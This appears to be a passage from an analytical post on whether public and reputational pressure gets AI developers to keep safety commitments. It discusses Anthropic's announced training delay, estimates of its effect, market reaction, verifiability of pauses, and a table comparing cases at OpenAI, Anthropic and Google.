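Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a model of AI progress to estimate that the delay would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small in his model because Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so the training run can start later with better methods.

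Lifland was more impressed by Anthropic's smaller-sounding promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve its successors. He estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of very rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Anthropic calls the waiting period an experiment, which would make it easy to drop.

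Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, and ABC News reports that they closed up 15.9% at $106.45. Going by the company's first-day valuation, that added roughly $195 billion to its value. The rise does not show that investors like pauses, because rumors had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found a way to break encryption with AI, and some buyers may have read the delay as a sign that its next model was very powerful. If the delay itself did raise the price, the concession made money, so it is a poor test of whether reputation can force a company to accept a loss.

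Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a pause is real. One commenter on the LessWrong post wondered if Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in June that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos", and that whoever carried on in secret could take the lead. Anthropic has since let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, so falsely claiming a pause would be riskier than it was a year ago.

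### What the cases have in common

Four features could help pressure succeed: a clear text that critics can quote against the company, an organized audience, a concession the company can easily make, and a regulator that could intervene.

| Case | Clear text | Organized audience | Cheap concession | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Yes, in leaked documents | Former staff | Yes | Only later |
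| OpenAI's nonprofit, 2025 | Yes, in its legal structure | Former staff, charities and others | Partly | Two, able to go to court |
| Anthropic's missing commitments, 2025 | Yes | One small watchdog | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | No | Users | Yes | No |
| OpenAI's pause, August 2026 | Yes, the Critical level | Staff of several developers | Unclear | Yes |
| Anthropic's pause, summer 2026 | No | Staff of several developers | Unclear | Yes |
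| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | No | Critics, protesters and former staff | Disputed | Yes |

Somebody was watching or organizing in every case, but this did not guarantee success. Google signed its classified contract in April 2026 despite its employees' letter. Clear wording was not enough either. Google removed its list of excluded applications and Anthropic removed its old pause commitment, though both were fairly clear.

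The successes differ from the failures more clearly in how little they required of the developer. OpenAI gave up a clause that it said it had never used, Anthropic added some text to a website, and Google's protesters won the right to criticize the company but not an end to its military contracts. OpenAI's amended Pentagon contract also fits, because the company tightened one clause and kept the deal. OpenAI made its largest concession, over the nonprofit, when two regulators could have taken it to court. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, but none of them shows public criticism alone forcing a developer to give up something it badly wanted.

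### Concessions that everyone hears about

The list of cases is misleading in two opposite ways. One is that it can make companies look more responsive to critics than they are, because they like to publicize concessions and can most easily afford cheap ones. Suppose critics press Corvane for twenty changes, ten costing $5 million each and ten costing $500 million each. If Corvane would pay up to $50 million to end any one of these criticisms, it would make the ten cheap changes and announce them all. Someone who counted its announcements would conclude that it listens to critics, even though it refused the ten expensive changes.

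When concern for its reputation stops a developer from weakening a pledge, the decision leaves no trace, so the public record undercounts such cases. Publicity also inflates the count of small concessions, but the two errors do not cancel out, because the hidden cases could include very large ones. The public record is therefore least informative about the decisions with the most at stake.

Reputation may also influence developers through recruitment, where few outsiders would see it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become "much more interested" in the practice. He has an interest in saying this, because it supports his case for building advanced AI at a company that cares about safety.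 Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates name such practices partly to show they will fit in at Anthropic, which could give its rivals a false idea of what recruits want. But if Amodei is right, companies have adopted safety practices without any public campaign, to compete for staff, and might hesitate to drop them for the same reason. Recruiters at those companies could say whether candidates' objections ever stopped a change. So could the evaluators now working inside Anthropic, if they saw the proposals its managers rejected.
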